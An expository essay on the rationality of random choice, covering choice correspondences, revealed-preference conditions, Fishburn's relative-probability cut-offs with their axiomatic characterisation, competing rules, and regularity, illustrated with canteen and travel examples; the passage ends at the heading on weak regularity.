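# Regularity, Fishburn's choice correspondences and the rationality of random choice

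## Random choice, choice correspondences and what rationality means for each

Random choice, also called stochastic choice, occurs when a person faces the same options on several occasions and does not pick the same one each time. It is common. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) cites experiments going back to Amos Tversky's in 1969 in which people chose differently in apparently identical situations, even at very short intervals. Decision theorists describe such behaviour with probabilities. The classical theory of rational choice, however, concerns deterministic rules, under which a person ranks the options and picks one that no other available option ranks above. It is not obvious how this standard of rationality carries over to probabilities.

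Suppose a canteen serves juice, tea and coffee, and on many days one of the three has run out. Somebody records what one customer takes over a long period. The figures below come from Im's (2024) slides on *Stochastic Choice Theory* by Tomasz Strzalecki, which give them for three options x, y and z.

| On offer | Juice (x) | Tea (y) | Coffee (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice and tea | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
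| Juice and coffee | 0.1 | – | 0.9 |
| Tea and coffee | – | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each row is a menu, a finite, non-empty set of options from which the person chooses one. S and T are menus, and X is the set of all options. A random choice function P gives the probability P(x,S) that the person chooses x from menu S. The probabilities within a menu add up to 1, and an option that is not on the menu has probability 0. In the canteen, P(tea, {tea, coffee}) is 0.7. Many authors call P a stochastic choice function.

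### Two readings of a choice probability

A figure of 0.7 for tea could mean that one customer took tea on seven days in ten, or that seven customers in ten took tea, each perhaps drinking the same thing every day. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, illustrate the population reading with two shops. The analyst knows how many people bought Italian wine in one and French cheese in the other, but not whether the people who bought French in one shop bought Italian in the other. The analyst then tries to find out whether some mixture of people, each with a stable ranking, could have produced the totals. On the individual reading, the analyst watches one person long enough to infer the rule that person uses to randomise.

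The difference matters a great deal when judging rationality. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act as an unflinching republican or an astute socialist, facing the same set of issues each time. They argue that the politician is inconsistent, and most people would agree. Yet a parliament split evenly between the two camps would produce the same probabilities even if every member were consistent. The rationality of random choice is therefore a question about the individual reading, in which P describes one person.

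Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) point out that P has an empirical and a theoretical sense even for one person. Empirically, P(x,S) is the relative frequency with which the person chose x from S. Theoretically, it is the actual probability of that choice, either because the person's behaviour is intrinsically probabilistic or because the modeller has only partial information about it. The two can differ when probabilities are small. For example, a customer who never took juice in twenty visits may still have some chance of taking it on the next.

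### Choice correspondences and the rankings behind them

The deterministic counterpart of P is a choice correspondence C. For each menu S, it gives a non-empty set C(S) of the options in S that the person regards as worth choosing. This set may have several members. If C({tea, coffee}) = {tea, coffee}, the customer would accept either, but C does not specify how often the customer chooses each one.

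A rational C must be based on a consistent ranking. Let x ≿ y mean that x is at least as good as y. The relation ≿ is a preorder if every option is at least as good as itself (reflexivity) and if x ≿ y and y ≿ z imply x ≿ z (transitivity). If x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x does not, the person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the person is indifferent, and if neither holds, the pair is unranked. A preorder is complete if it leaves no pair unranked.

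An option is *best* in a menu if it is at least as good as every other option there, and *unbeaten* if no other option there is strictly preferred to it. The two notions coincide under a complete preorder but can differ under an incomplete one, as Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate with a story from Tversky (1972). Someone in New York is so torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome that they would be content to toss a coin. They are then also offered the Paris trip with one dollar off. They prefer this to the full-price Paris trip, but they still can't rank it against Rome. When all three trips are on offer, Rome and the discounted Paris trip are both unbeaten, and neither is best.

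The traveller cannot be indifferent between Paris and Rome if the ranking is transitive. If Rome were exactly as good as Paris, discounted Paris would be strictly better than both, yet Rome is still chosen when the discounted trip is available. A third option can therefore reveal the difference between indifference and indecision. This is the central idea of *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006), which challenges the common belief in economics that the preferences revealed by choice must be complete. *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental* (Ribeiro, 2016) turns the idea into a direct test. Two options are behaviourally indifferent if, whenever one replaces the other, the substitute is worth choosing exactly when the original was and the rest of the chosen set stays the same. Paris and Rome fail this test because adding the discounted trip removes Paris from the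 chosen set but not Rome.

A choice correspondence is *rational* if there is a preorder under which, for every menu S, C(S) is exactly the set of unbeaten options in S, and *completely rational* if there is a complete preorder that does this. Rationality here requires only that a person's choices be consistent, not that the tastes behind them be wise. Whether it should also require decisiveness is disputed. Ok and Tserenjigmid hold that it should not, since a consistent person may lack information, be unable to perceive a small difference, or care about several attributes that favour different options. The Paris and Rome case seems to me too small a quirk to count as a defect of reason, and it is hard to see what the traveller ought to do differently.

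### Four conditions on deterministic choice

Nobody observes a ranking directly, so the theory needs conditions that an observer can check on C itself.

The Chernoff condition holds when an option worth choosing from a menu is also worth choosing from every smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S). *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) traces the condition to Chernoff (1954); it is also called Amartya Sen's property α. A customer violates it if she considers both juice and tea worth taking from the full range, but only juice once the coffee has run out.

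Sen explained the Chernoff condition by saying that a world champion must also be the champion of his own country. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* objects that "champion" is too strong a word for the members of C(S). Suppose that majorities on a committee prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. All three then look equally eligible from the full set, while a is the obvious choice from a and b alone, yet the Chernoff condition would make b eligible there too. This objection is serious for committees but has less force for a single person, because it depends on a cycle of strict preferences, and a person with a transitive ranking has no such cycle.

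The Chernoff condition uses choices from large menus to constrain choices from smaller ones, while the Condorcet condition does the reverse. If x is worth choosing from {x,y} for every other option y in S, then x is worth choosing from S. A customer violates this condition if both drinks in every pair are worth choosing to them, but only juice is worth choosing when all three are on offer.

The No-Cycle condition applies only to choices from pairs. It requires that if C({x,y}) = {x} and C({y,z}) = {y}, then C({x,z}) = {x}. In one of Ribeiro's examples, the customer violates it by choosing only juice over tea and only tea over coffee, but accepting either juice or coffee. These choices are not transitive, but they contain no cycle, so Ribeiro's own label, transitivity of strict choice, describes the condition better.

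The last condition is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP), which holds when C(S) = C(T) ∩ S for all menus S ⊆ T such that C(T) ∩ S is non-empty. If a menu shrinks and some of the options worth choosing remain, then those options, and no others, are worth choosing from the smaller menu. Equivalently, if x is worth choosing from some menu that contains y, then x is worth choosing from any other menu that contains x and from which y is worth choosing. The traveller violates WARP. Rome and discounted Paris are worth choosing from the three trips. When the discounted trip is removed, WARP requires that only Rome be worth choosing, but the traveller regards full-price Paris as worth choosing too.

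The table gives all four cases. In the last row x is Rome, y discounted Paris and z Paris at full price.

| What fails | C({x,y}) | C({x,z}) | C({y,z}) | C({x,y,z}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff and WARP | x | x | y | x, y |
| Condorcet and WARP | x, y | x, z | y, z | x |
| No-Cycle and WARP | x | x, z | y | x |
| WARP only | x, y | x, z | y | x, y |

Each of the Chernoff, Condorcet and No-Cycle conditions can thus fail while the other two hold, so none of them is redundant. Together they are exactly enough. By a theorem of Ribeiro and Riella (2017), in *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference*, a choice correspondence is rational if and only if it satisfies the Chernoff, Condorcet and No-Cycle conditions. (The "regular" of that title is a property of preorders and has no connection with regularity, the condition on probabilities.)

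Ribeiro's master's thesis contains a short proof of an equivalent statement, and the argument carries over directly. Let x ≻ y mean that C({x,y}) = {x}, which defines a strict preference. The No-Cycle condition makes this relation transitive. For any menu S, if x is in C(S), the Chernoff condition implies that x is in C({x,y}) for every y in S, so no y in S satisfies y ≻ x. Conversely, if no y in S satisfies y ≻ x, then x is in every C({x,y}), and the Condorcet condition implies that x is in C(S). So C(S) is exactly the set of options in S to which nothing in S is strictly preferred. The other direction, from a preorder to the three conditions, follows from the definitions, with No-Cycle following from the transitivity of ≻.

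The proof also shows what each condition contributes. Sen's expansion condition, γ, requires that an option worth choosing from each of several menus be worth choosing from their union. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) restates his result that α and γ hold together exactly when some binary relation, not necessarily transitive, represents C. Given the Chernoff condition, γ and the Condorcet condition are equivalent, since both amount to building the choice from a large menu out of choices from pairs. No-Cycle then makes the relation transitive.

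This construction uses only strict preferences, so C may fit more than one preorder. Suppose a customer strictly prefers both juice and tea to coffee, and juice and tea are both worth choosing when offered together. An observer could treat the customer as indifferent between juice and tea or leave the two unranked, and C would be the same. However, a choice correspondence satisfies WARP if and only if it is completely rational, and in that case only one complete preorder fits it. Ribeiro calls this result the fundamental theorem of revealed preference.

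### Conditions and models for choice probabilities

Work on random choice has its own conditions, which apply to P directly and make no use of C.

One of the simplest is *regularity*: adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already in it.

P(x,T) ≤ P(x,S) whenever x ∈ S ⊆ T.

Regularity resembles the Chernoff condition, with "no less probable" in place of "still worth choosing". The canteen customer violates it by choosing tea with probability 0.7 when the only other option is coffee, but 0.8 when juice is also available.

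*Random utility* is the hypothesis that, each time a person chooses, they draw a strict ranking from a fixed probability distribution μ and take the highest-ranked option available.

P(x,S) = μ(all rankings that place x above everything else in S).

Any P of this kind satisfies regularity, because a ranking that puts an option first in a menu also puts it first in every subset of that menu containing the option. The canteen figures therefore have no random utility explanation.

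In *Luce's model* each option has a positive weight u, and its probability is its share of the total weight on the menu.

P(x,S) = u(x) / Σ u(y), summing over all y in S.

In an example from Ok and Tserenjigmid, x, y and z have weights of 20, 19 and 18, so the person picks x over y with probability 20/39 and y over z with probability 19/37, both barely more than a half. When choice follows fixed weights like these, the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same in every menu that contains them both. The canteen customer's choices don't fit this pattern, because the ratio of tea to coffee is 7 to 3 when those are the only drinks and 8 to 1 when there is also juice.

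*Stochastic transitivity* comes in three strengths, all concerned with pairs. Write p(x,y) for P(x,{x,y}), and suppose that p(x,y) ≥ ½ and p(y,z) ≥ ½, so that the person chooses x over y, and y over z, at least half the time. Then P is

- weakly transitive if p(x,z) ≥ ½ in every such case,
- moderately transitive if p(x,z) ≥ min{p(x,y), p(y,z)} in every such case,
- strongly transitive if p(x,z) ≥ max{p(x,y), p(y,z)} in every such case.

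The canteen customer chooses tea over coffee with probability 0.7, coffee over juice with probability 0.9 and tea over juice with probability 0.7. These choices satisfy weak and moderate transitivity but not the strong form, which would require at least 0.9 for tea over juice. Failing the strong form is not a serious fault. The traveller fails it too, choosing discounted Paris over Paris every time and Paris over Rome half the time, but discounted Paris over Rome only half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid report that numerous experiments have refuted it. Moderate transitivity has a more natural interpretation. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) proves that it holds exactly when the probability of choosing one option over another depends on their difference in utility divided by a measure of how different they are, and that measure behaves like a distance. When options are easy to compare,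 such as the same trip at two prices, a tiny difference in value then makes the choice nearly certain.

Random utility can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a person draws one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy with equal probability, each written from best to worst. Two of the three place x above y, two place y above z, and two place z above x, so each of these choices has probability 2/3. In a population of three equal groups this is ordinary disagreement, but in one person the same pattern would be irrational under the classical theory if the choices were certain.

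The canteen customer presents the reverse problem. The figures violate regularity, and therefore random utility and Luce's model. But if an observer turns them into a choice correspondence by keeping only the drink the customer takes most often from each menu, the result is tea over coffee over juice, which is completely rational. Keeping every drink the customer ever takes gives C(S) = S for each menu, which is also completely rational, since someone indifferent among all three would behave this way. The mathematician Peter Fishburn introduced cut-offs between these extremes in 1978. If the observer keeps every drink that the customer takes at least a fifth as often as the favourite on the same menu, coffee is kept when paired with tea or with juice but not when all three are available, which violates the Condorcet condition.

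Which random choice functions should count as rational? Can we use the deterministic theory to answer this, when the same customer counts as rational or not under it depending on how an observer turns probabilities into choices?

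## Rules for turning choice probabilities into a set of choices

Nobody can observe a choice correspondence directly. A customer who is indifferent between juice and tea has C({juice, tea}) = {juice, tea}, but on any one day she takes only one drink. On the usual interpretation, which *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) repeats, the set contains the options a person "might choose", while a record contains only what the person did choose. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) remark in *Inferential Choice Theory* that alert students regularly embarrass their teachers with this point, since the theory's appeal is supposed to be that choices, unlike preferences, are observable.

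Some textbooks avoid the problem by assuming that C(S) always has exactly one member. A single observation then reveals C(S), but the assumption rules out indifference and therefore the standard model of the consumer.

Experimenters have tried to elicit the whole set of options that a subject finds worth choosing. In a design by Bouacida, described by Balakrishnan and colleagues, subjects may pick several options from a menu. They earn a small bonus for doing so and then receive one of their picks at random. Other experimenters ask unpaid follow-up questions about how strongly the subject prefers the chosen option. The bonus may tempt people to add options they would never have taken, and unpaid questions give them no financial reason to answer accurately. Neither design can be applied to choices that have already been recorded. Many people will also let a randomising device choose between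 two options for them, but this doesn't show that they find both worth choosing, because some of them may prefer the gamble to either option.

Another approach is to observe repeated choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) observe that a person who is indifferent among several options, or unable to compare them, may pick one at random each time. Over many occasions, all the acceptable options should therefore be chosen, but some choices will be mistakes. Someone who takes x rather than y once in a thousand times may have done so by accident. Counting everything the person ever chooses as acceptable would include such mistakes, while counting only the most frequent choice would exclude an option that the person takes 49 times in 100. The rules below are meant to avoid both problems. They all assume that P is known exactly, but real data provide only a sample, so a statistical test is also needed.

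### Relative probability and the Fishburn family

Fishburn addressed the problem in *Choice probabilities and choice functions* (*Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, 1978). According to Martinetti, Montes and colleagues, in *On a Correspondence Between Probabilistic And Fuzzy Choice Functions*, he was responding to a lack of results connecting choice functions with choice probabilities. He constructed a choice function from P and looked for conditions on P that would make it rational. In particular, he wanted to know when the choice function at every cut-off in his family maximises some utility function. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the family for a different purpose, to infer which options a person finds acceptable.

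Ok and Tserenjigmid explain why Fishburn needed more than one cut-off. If a person chooses x over y 99 times in 100, {x} is a sensible deterministic summary, but if the figure is 51 times in 100, {x,y} is a much better one. Keeping only the most likely option gives {x} in both cases, and keeping everything gives {x,y} in both, so neither rule suits both cases. A single cut-off halfway between these extremes would handle both well, so the example does not quite establish the need for a whole family of cut-offs. That need comes from intermediate cases, such as 80 times in 100, where reasonable observers may disagree about whether y is a real choice or a recurring mistake.

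Call the most likely option in a menu the favourite. The relative probability of x is its probability divided by the favourite's.

P*(x,S) = P(x,S) / max P(y,S), with the maximum taken over all y in S.

The Fishburn family then consists of the choice correspondences

C_λ(S) = {x in S : P*(x,S) ≥ λ} for 0 < λ ≤ 1, and

C_0(S) = {x in S : P(x,S) > 0}.

The case λ = 0 needs its own line because the condition P* ≥ 0 would admit options that the person never chooses.

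Suppose the canteen serves four lunches, and a customer takes soup with probability 0.5, curry with 0.3, pasta with 0.15 and salad with 0.05. Dividing each probability by the largest, 0.5, gives relative probabilities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Cut-off λ | Lunches in C_λ |
|---|---|
| from 0 to 0.1 | soup, curry, pasta, salad |
| above 0.1, up to 0.3 | soup, curry, pasta |
| above 0.3, up to 0.6 | soup, curry |
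| above 0.6, up to 1 | soup |

As λ rises, the set can only shrink, and it always contains the favourite. With finitely many options, it changes only finitely many times. Every positive cut-off below the smallest positive relative probability gives the same sets as λ = 0, so any property of the sets that holds for all λ above 0 also holds at 0.

In a pair the rule reduces to a fixed threshold. If x is the less likely option and has probability p, the favourite has 1 − p, and p/(1 − p) ≥ λ is the same condition as

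p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

A cut-off of λ = 0.25 therefore keeps any option the person chooses from the pair at least one time in five. The threshold rises to one time in three with λ = 0.5 and one time in two with λ = 1.

In larger menus, no single threshold on x's probability decides whether x survives, because the favourite's probability can vary while that of x stays the same. In a menu of n options, x certainly survives if its probability p is at least λ/(1 + λ), because no other option can have more than 1 − p. It certainly drops out if p is below λ/(n − 1 + λ), because the other n − 1 options share 1 − p and the largest share is at least the average. For four options and λ = 0.5, these bounds are 1/3 and 1/7. Pasta, at 0.15, lies between them. It drops out of the lunch menu because soup has 0.5, but it would survive if the other three lunches had equal probabilities of about 0.28. The rule is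 therefore stricter when one option dominates the menu than when the person spreads their choices widely.

### Four axioms and the theorem

Dividing by the highest probability is only one way to decide what counts as a choice. Balakrishnan and colleagues justify it by asking what conditions any such rule should satisfy. A rule takes any random choice function P on a set X of at least three options and returns a choice correspondence, C_P, which must never include an option with probability 0. They also impose four axioms on the rule.

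*Anonymity* requires that if P and Q give the same probabilities in a menu S, then C_P(S) = C_Q(S). If two customers choose from a menu of soup, curry, pasta and salad with the same probabilities, they must be assigned the same set of acceptable lunches from it, however differently they choose from other menus. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that the axiom would not suit a method that uses a person's choices across all menus to judge how low a probability must be to count as a mistake.

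*Monotonicity across pairs* concerns two-option menus S and T under the same P. If the rule keeps x in S, and the person chooses z from T at least as often as x from S, then the rule must keep z in T. Together with anonymity, this means that whether the rule keeps an option in a pair depends only on how often the person chooses it. Suppose the New York traveller takes the full-price Paris trip instead of the discounted one 5 times in 100, and also chooses Paris over Rome 5 times in 100. The first choice is almost certainly a mistake, since nobody prefers to pay a dollar more for the same trip, but the second could well reflect a real preference. Monotonicity is more demanding than it looks because it requires the observer to treat both cases alike.

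*Continuity on pairs* is mainly technical. If the rule keeps both options of a pair for every random choice function in a sequence, and the smaller of the two probabilities converges to a positive number, then the rule must also keep both options in the limit. Without this axiom, an observer could use "more than a quarter as likely as the favourite" in place of "at least a quarter". The limit has to be positive because a sequence such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... converges to 0, and the rule must exclude an option with probability 0.

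*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the only axiom that links pairs to larger menus. Let y be the favourite in S. If the ratio of x's probability to y's is the same in S as in the pair {x,y}, the rule must keep x in S exactly when it keeps x in the pair. In the lunch menu, the odds of curry against soup are 3 to 5. If the customer chooses curry with probability 0.375 when only curry and soup are available, the odds are the same, so the rule must keep curry in both menus or in neither.

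The theorem is that a rule satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is a Fishburn cut-off, meaning that there is a unique λ from 0 to 1 such that C_P = C_λ for every P.

Checking that the cut-offs satisfy the axioms is simple. The proof of the converse starts with pairs. Monotonicity, as stated, compares two pairs under one random choice function. To compare P on a pair S with Q on a different pair T, the proof uses a third function that agrees with P on S and with Q on T. By anonymity, the rule assigns this function the same set on S as it assigns P, and the same set on T as it assigns Q, so monotonicity can be applied to the third function. If S and T are the same pair, the comparison is made through another pair that contains a third option, which is why X needs at least three options. Whether the rule includes an option in the set chosen from a pair therefore depends only on the option's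 probability, and if one probability is high enough, so is every higher one.

There is therefore a threshold t. It cannot exceed 1/2, because a choice set is never empty. When both options have probability 1/2, at least one of them is in the choice set, and by monotonicity so is the other. If t is positive, an option with probability exactly t is in the choice set by continuity. If t is 0, the choice set contains exactly the options with positive probability. Setting λ = t/(1 − t) makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ), which is the Fishburn cut-off for pairs. Different values of λ give different thresholds, so λ is unique.

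For a menu S of three or more options, let y be the favourite and x any other member. Let Q agree with P everywhere except on {x,y}, where Q gives x and y the same odds as they have in S. For curry and soup this means probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625, whatever the customer really does when offered only those two. Since P and Q agree on S, anonymity implies that C_P(S) = C_Q(S). Since the odds under Q match, independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that x is in C_Q(S) exactly when x is in C_Q({x,y}). By the result for pairs, x is therefore in C_P(S) exactly when P(x,S) ≥ λP(y,S).

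Combined with anonymity, independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to everyone, even though it seems to apply only to people whose odds stay the same when the menu grows. Anonymity lets the observer replace anyone's behaviour in the pair with behaviour that keeps the odds the same.

### Why independence is the contestable axiom

The first three axioms are sufficient for pairs alone. Most experiments that repeat the same choices with the same person use pairs, so for most existing data an observer can adopt a Fishburn cut-off without taking a view on independence of irrelevant alternatives. For larger menus, adopting the cut-off depends entirely on accepting that independence condition.

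The axiom is based on the constant odds of Luce's model, which *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) calls odds independence. Luce's condition is a hypothesis about the chooser, and people tend to violate it when they face nearly identical options. The axiom of Balakrishnan and colleagues restricts the observer instead. A customer's odds may change freely from menu to menu, but the observer must interpret the same odds in the same way everywhere. Evidence against Luce's model is therefore not necessarily evidence against the axiom. The two share a weakness, though, since adding a duplicate of the favourite can change which other options are kept. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer a modest defence of the axiom, saying that its consequences deserve exploration before anyone relaxes it.

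The same relative probability may not mean the same thing in every menu. Suppose a customer always wants soup, but one time in ten her attention lapses and she picks at random from the whole menu, including soup. From soup and curry she takes curry with probability 0.05 and soup with 0.95, so curry has a relative probability of 1/19, or about 0.053. From all four lunches she takes each unwanted dish with probability 0.025 and soup with 0.925, which gives 1/37, or about 0.027. Lapses alone therefore explain a relative probability of 0.053 in the pair but only about half of it in the larger menu. If curry had a relative probability of 0.053 in both menus, an observer who knew this might exclude curry from the set of choices for the pair but include it for the menu of four, which independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids.

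### Other rules, applied to the lunch menu

Most of the alternatives to the Fishburn family satisfy the other axioms and break this one.

| Rule | Result for the lunch menu | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fishburn cut-off at λ = 0.25 | soup, curry, pasta | none |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | soup, curry | independence; can also leave nothing |
| Probability of at least 0.2, or else the favourite | soup, curry | independence |
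| Two most likely options | soup, curry | independence |
| λ = 1/n in a menu of n | soup, curry, pasta | independence |
| Nearest equal split | soup, curry | independence |
| Best-fitting single ranking | soup, unless other menus count against it | anonymity, monotonicity |
| Fuzzy choice function | soup 1, curry 0.6, pasta 0.3, salad 0.1 | axioms do not apply |

A fixed absolute threshold keeps x whenever P(x,S) ≥ θ. In pairs, a threshold of 0.2 matches the Fishburn cut-off at λ = 0.25. On the lunch menu, however, the fixed threshold drops pasta, whose probability is 0.15, while the Fishburn cut-off keeps it because its relative probability is 0.3. In a pair with soup at the same odds, pasta would have a probability of about 0.23, and the fixed threshold would keep it. The bigger problem is that a fixed threshold may exclude every option. With θ = 0.6 no lunch qualifies, and with θ = 0.2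 no dish qualifies on a menu of six equally popular dishes. The rule then does not produce a choice correspondence, so the theorem does not cover it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid empty choice sets by selecting the favourite when it does not reach the threshold, so x is included if P(x,S) ≥ min{θ, max P(y,S)}. With θ = 0.6, the rule now selects soup from the lunch menu. For low thresholds, it still conflicts with independence. When θ is at least 1/2, the rule includes only favourites and is the same as the Fishburn cut-off at λ = 1.

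The rule that keeps the two most likely options selects soup and curry, and would do so even if the customer took soup 97 times in 100 and curry only twice. In a pair it keeps any option with positive probability, but in the lunch menu it drops pasta despite a relative probability of 0.3. The formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues give does not quite match their description of the rule. Taken literally, it finds the second most likely option from what the person chooses once the favourite is removed from the menu. That is a different menu, so this version of the rule breaks anonymity too.

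The cut-off can be made to fall as the menu grows, on the view that a given fraction of the favourite's probability is harder to reach when there are many options. In an example by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a person chooses x over y one time in three. When six more options join the menu, y has probability 0.3, and x and the six new options have 0.1 each. With λ = 0.5 for both menus, x is in the choice set for the pair but not for the menu of eight, although only y has a higher probability there. An observer who finds this unacceptable can use a smaller λ for larger menus. With λ = 1/n, for instance, the cut-off is 0.5 for pairs and 0.25 for the four lunches, so pasta stays in the choice set for the four but would drop out of a pair if its probability relative to the favourite's were the same.

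Lapses of attention like those of the soup lover would justify such a rule, because they give each unwanted option a smaller relative probability as the menu grows. But relative probabilities may not fall in general. The ratio version of weak scalability, one of the conditions Martinetti and colleagues propose for rational random choice, implies that the ratio of two options' probabilities can only move closer to one when the menu expands. If people behaved like that, a falling cut-off would make an already lenient rule more lenient.

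### The nearest deterministic rule

An observer could also look for the deterministic behaviour closest to P, rather than fixing a cut-off. The result depends on how distance is measured. One simple measure treats a set of k options as if the person chose each with probability 1/k, and adds up the absolute differences from the actual probabilities. For the lunch menu, the total is 1 for soup alone, 0.4 for soup and curry, about 0.43 for soup, curry and pasta, and 0.6 for all four, so soup and curry are the nearest set. This rule is equivalent to the Fishburn cut-off at λ = 1/3 for pairs, but not for larger menus. If the favourite has probability 0.4 and five other options have 0.12 each, the nearest set contains all six, even though the less likely option in a pair with the same odds would be excluded.

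Ok and Tserenjigmid note that for any λ there is a distance under which C_λ is the nearest choice correspondence to P. So choosing the nearest correspondence does not avoid the choice of a cut-off, because whoever picks the distance in effect picks the cut-off too, perhaps without noticing.

A more ambitious version uses the single ranking that best fits all the menus. Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, split the data into a part that a model explains and an unstructured remainder, and make the explained part as large as possible. When the model is a strict ranking with no randomness, the share it explains is the lowest probability, across all menus, with which the person chooses the top-ranked option available. The best ranking has the highest such minimum. For the canteen customer with three drinks, it is tea over coffee over juice.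 The customer chooses the top-ranked drink on the four menus with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so this ranking explains 70 per cent of the data.

This procedure breaks anonymity, because its selection from one menu depends on the data from the others. Suppose the data cover the lunch menu and the pair of soup and curry, and the customer takes curry from the pair nine times in ten. A ranking with soup on top explains only 0.1 of the data, while one with curry on top explains 0.3. The best-fitting rule therefore chooses curry from the lunch menu, although soup is the favourite there. If the figures in the pair were reversed, it would choose soup, with the lunch probabilities unchanged. Using all the evidence in this way may well be a virtue if the aim is to find a person's underlying ranking.

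Requiring a strict ranking is harder to defend for a single person. If they split evenly between the options in one pair, the explained share can be at most one half, however consistent they are elsewhere. The procedure also has to select one option from that pair and reject the other, which violates monotonicity. Ok and Tserenjigmid raise a related objection to Apesteguia and Ballester's earlier swap index, which counts how many better-ranked available options each choice passes over and weights the count by probability. With two options, the index gives its worst possible score to someone who tosses a fair coin because they are indifferent. That person is not irrational, and they score badly because the index's benchmark does not allow ties.

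### Keeping the degree instead of cutting

An observer could also avoid setting a threshold by using a fuzzy choice function, which assigns each option a degree of membership in the set of choices, from 0 to 1. Martinetti and colleagues credit Fishburn's 1978 paper with using P*(x,S) as this degree. The favourite then has degree 1, an option the person never chooses has degree 0, and curry belongs to the lunch customer's choices to degree 0.6. Keeping every option with a degree of at least λ gives C_λ, so one fuzzy choice function contains the whole Fishburn family.

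Martinetti, Montes and colleagues (2015), in *Fuzzy and probabilistic choice functions*, compare each option with the favourite by division and by two other operations from fuzzy logic. The minimum version gives the favourite degree 1 and every other option a degree equal to its probability. The Łukasiewicz version gives each option a degree of 1 minus the gap between its probability and the favourite's.

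| Version | Soup | Curry | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division (P*) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Cutting the minimum version at level θ gives exactly the absolute threshold with the favourite as fallback. The Łukasiewicz version gives degree 0.5 even to a dish the customer never takes, if the favourite has probability 0.5. Any cut at or below that level would therefore admit options that the basic requirement of Balakrishnan and colleagues excludes. Those who introduced this version in this setting call it "more optimistic" about unlikely options.

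Martinetti and colleagues see a practical advantage in the construction. It had been unclear how to observe a fuzzy choice function, but frequencies of choice are easy to record and can now supply the degrees. They add that the recording soon becomes burdensome, because ten options form 1,023 menus. The fuzzy approach also moves the arbitrary decision to the choice of an operation at the start. To call a fuzzy choice function rational, the observer has to say what transitivity means for preferences that hold to a degree, and that depends on the operation chosen.

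### Choosing λ

The theorem does not fix λ, and Balakrishnan and colleagues do not think any one value suits every purpose. They recommend a higher cut-off where they expect mistakes, for example when people choose under time pressure, with distractions or for low stakes. A lower one makes sense where there is reason to believe that even rare choices are sincere. The classifications are fairly safe near the ends of the scale. If an option is included when λ is close to 1, the person chooses it almost as often as the favourite, and it would be odd to deny that they find it acceptable. An option excluded even when λ is close to 0 is chosen so rarely that a mistake is the natural explanation.

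The advice to raise λ in noisy conditions has a limit, because setting λ far above the level that mistakes alone would produce discards real choices. Suppose a person's attention lapses four times in ten, and in each lapse they pick at random from a pair. An option they never want then has a probability of 0.2 and a relative probability of 0.25, so λ has to exceed 0.25 to exclude it. An option they deliberately take one time in ten when paying attention has a probability of 0.26 and a relative probability of about 0.35. A cut-off of 0.3 separates the two correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 excludes both.

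The observer could get a good estimate of the error rate from pairs in which one option is plainly worse, such as the same trip at two prices, since anyone who takes the more expensive one has presumably made a mistake. If the observer measures the error rate on one group of people and applies the resulting λ to everyone else in similar conditions, the rule remains a Fishburn cut-off. If they set a separate λ for each person from that person's record, two people with identical probabilities in a menu may end up with different choice sets, which violates anonymity. An observer with rich data on each individual may reasonably prefer to give up anonymity.

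Ok and Tserenjigmid avoid choosing a single λ by using every λ in (0,1]. They check whether the choice correspondence at each cut-off is rational, and compare people by the cut-offs at which it is. A conclusion that holds at every λ does not depend on where an observer would draw the line between a choice and a mistake, but it still depends on dividing each option's probability by the favourite's.

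## The regularity condition and its variants

The Fishburn cut-offs test P indirectly, through the sets of options they produce. Regularity applies to the probabilities themselves and requires that P(x,T) ≤ P(x,S) whenever x ∈ S ⊆ T. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, call it arguably the weakest and most plausible rationality condition in the literature on random choice. The idea is that options compete, so a new dish may take customers away from the dishes already on a menu, but it is hard to see how it could bring them more.

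### Single options and sets of options

Dasgupta and Pattanaik state regularity for sets. Let P(A,S) be the probability that the person's choice from S lies in A, which for a finite menu is the sum of P(x,S) over the options x in A. Regularity for sets requires that

P(A,T) ≤ P(A,S) whenever A ⊆ S ⊆ T.

Taking A = {x} in the condition for sets gives the condition for single options. Conversely, if the condition holds for each option in A, adding up the inequalities gives the condition for A. The two versions are therefore equivalent for finite menus, but they can differ for infinite ones. If a shopper's purchases are spread smoothly over everything she can afford, she buys any exact combination of goods with probability 0. The condition for single options then holds trivially, while the condition for sets still restricts her behaviour.

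If data exist for every menu, checking regularity only requires adding one option at a time, because any larger addition is a series of such steps. This takes six comparisons with three options and 22,950 with ten. The canteen customer fails two of the six, both for tea.

### Weak regularity

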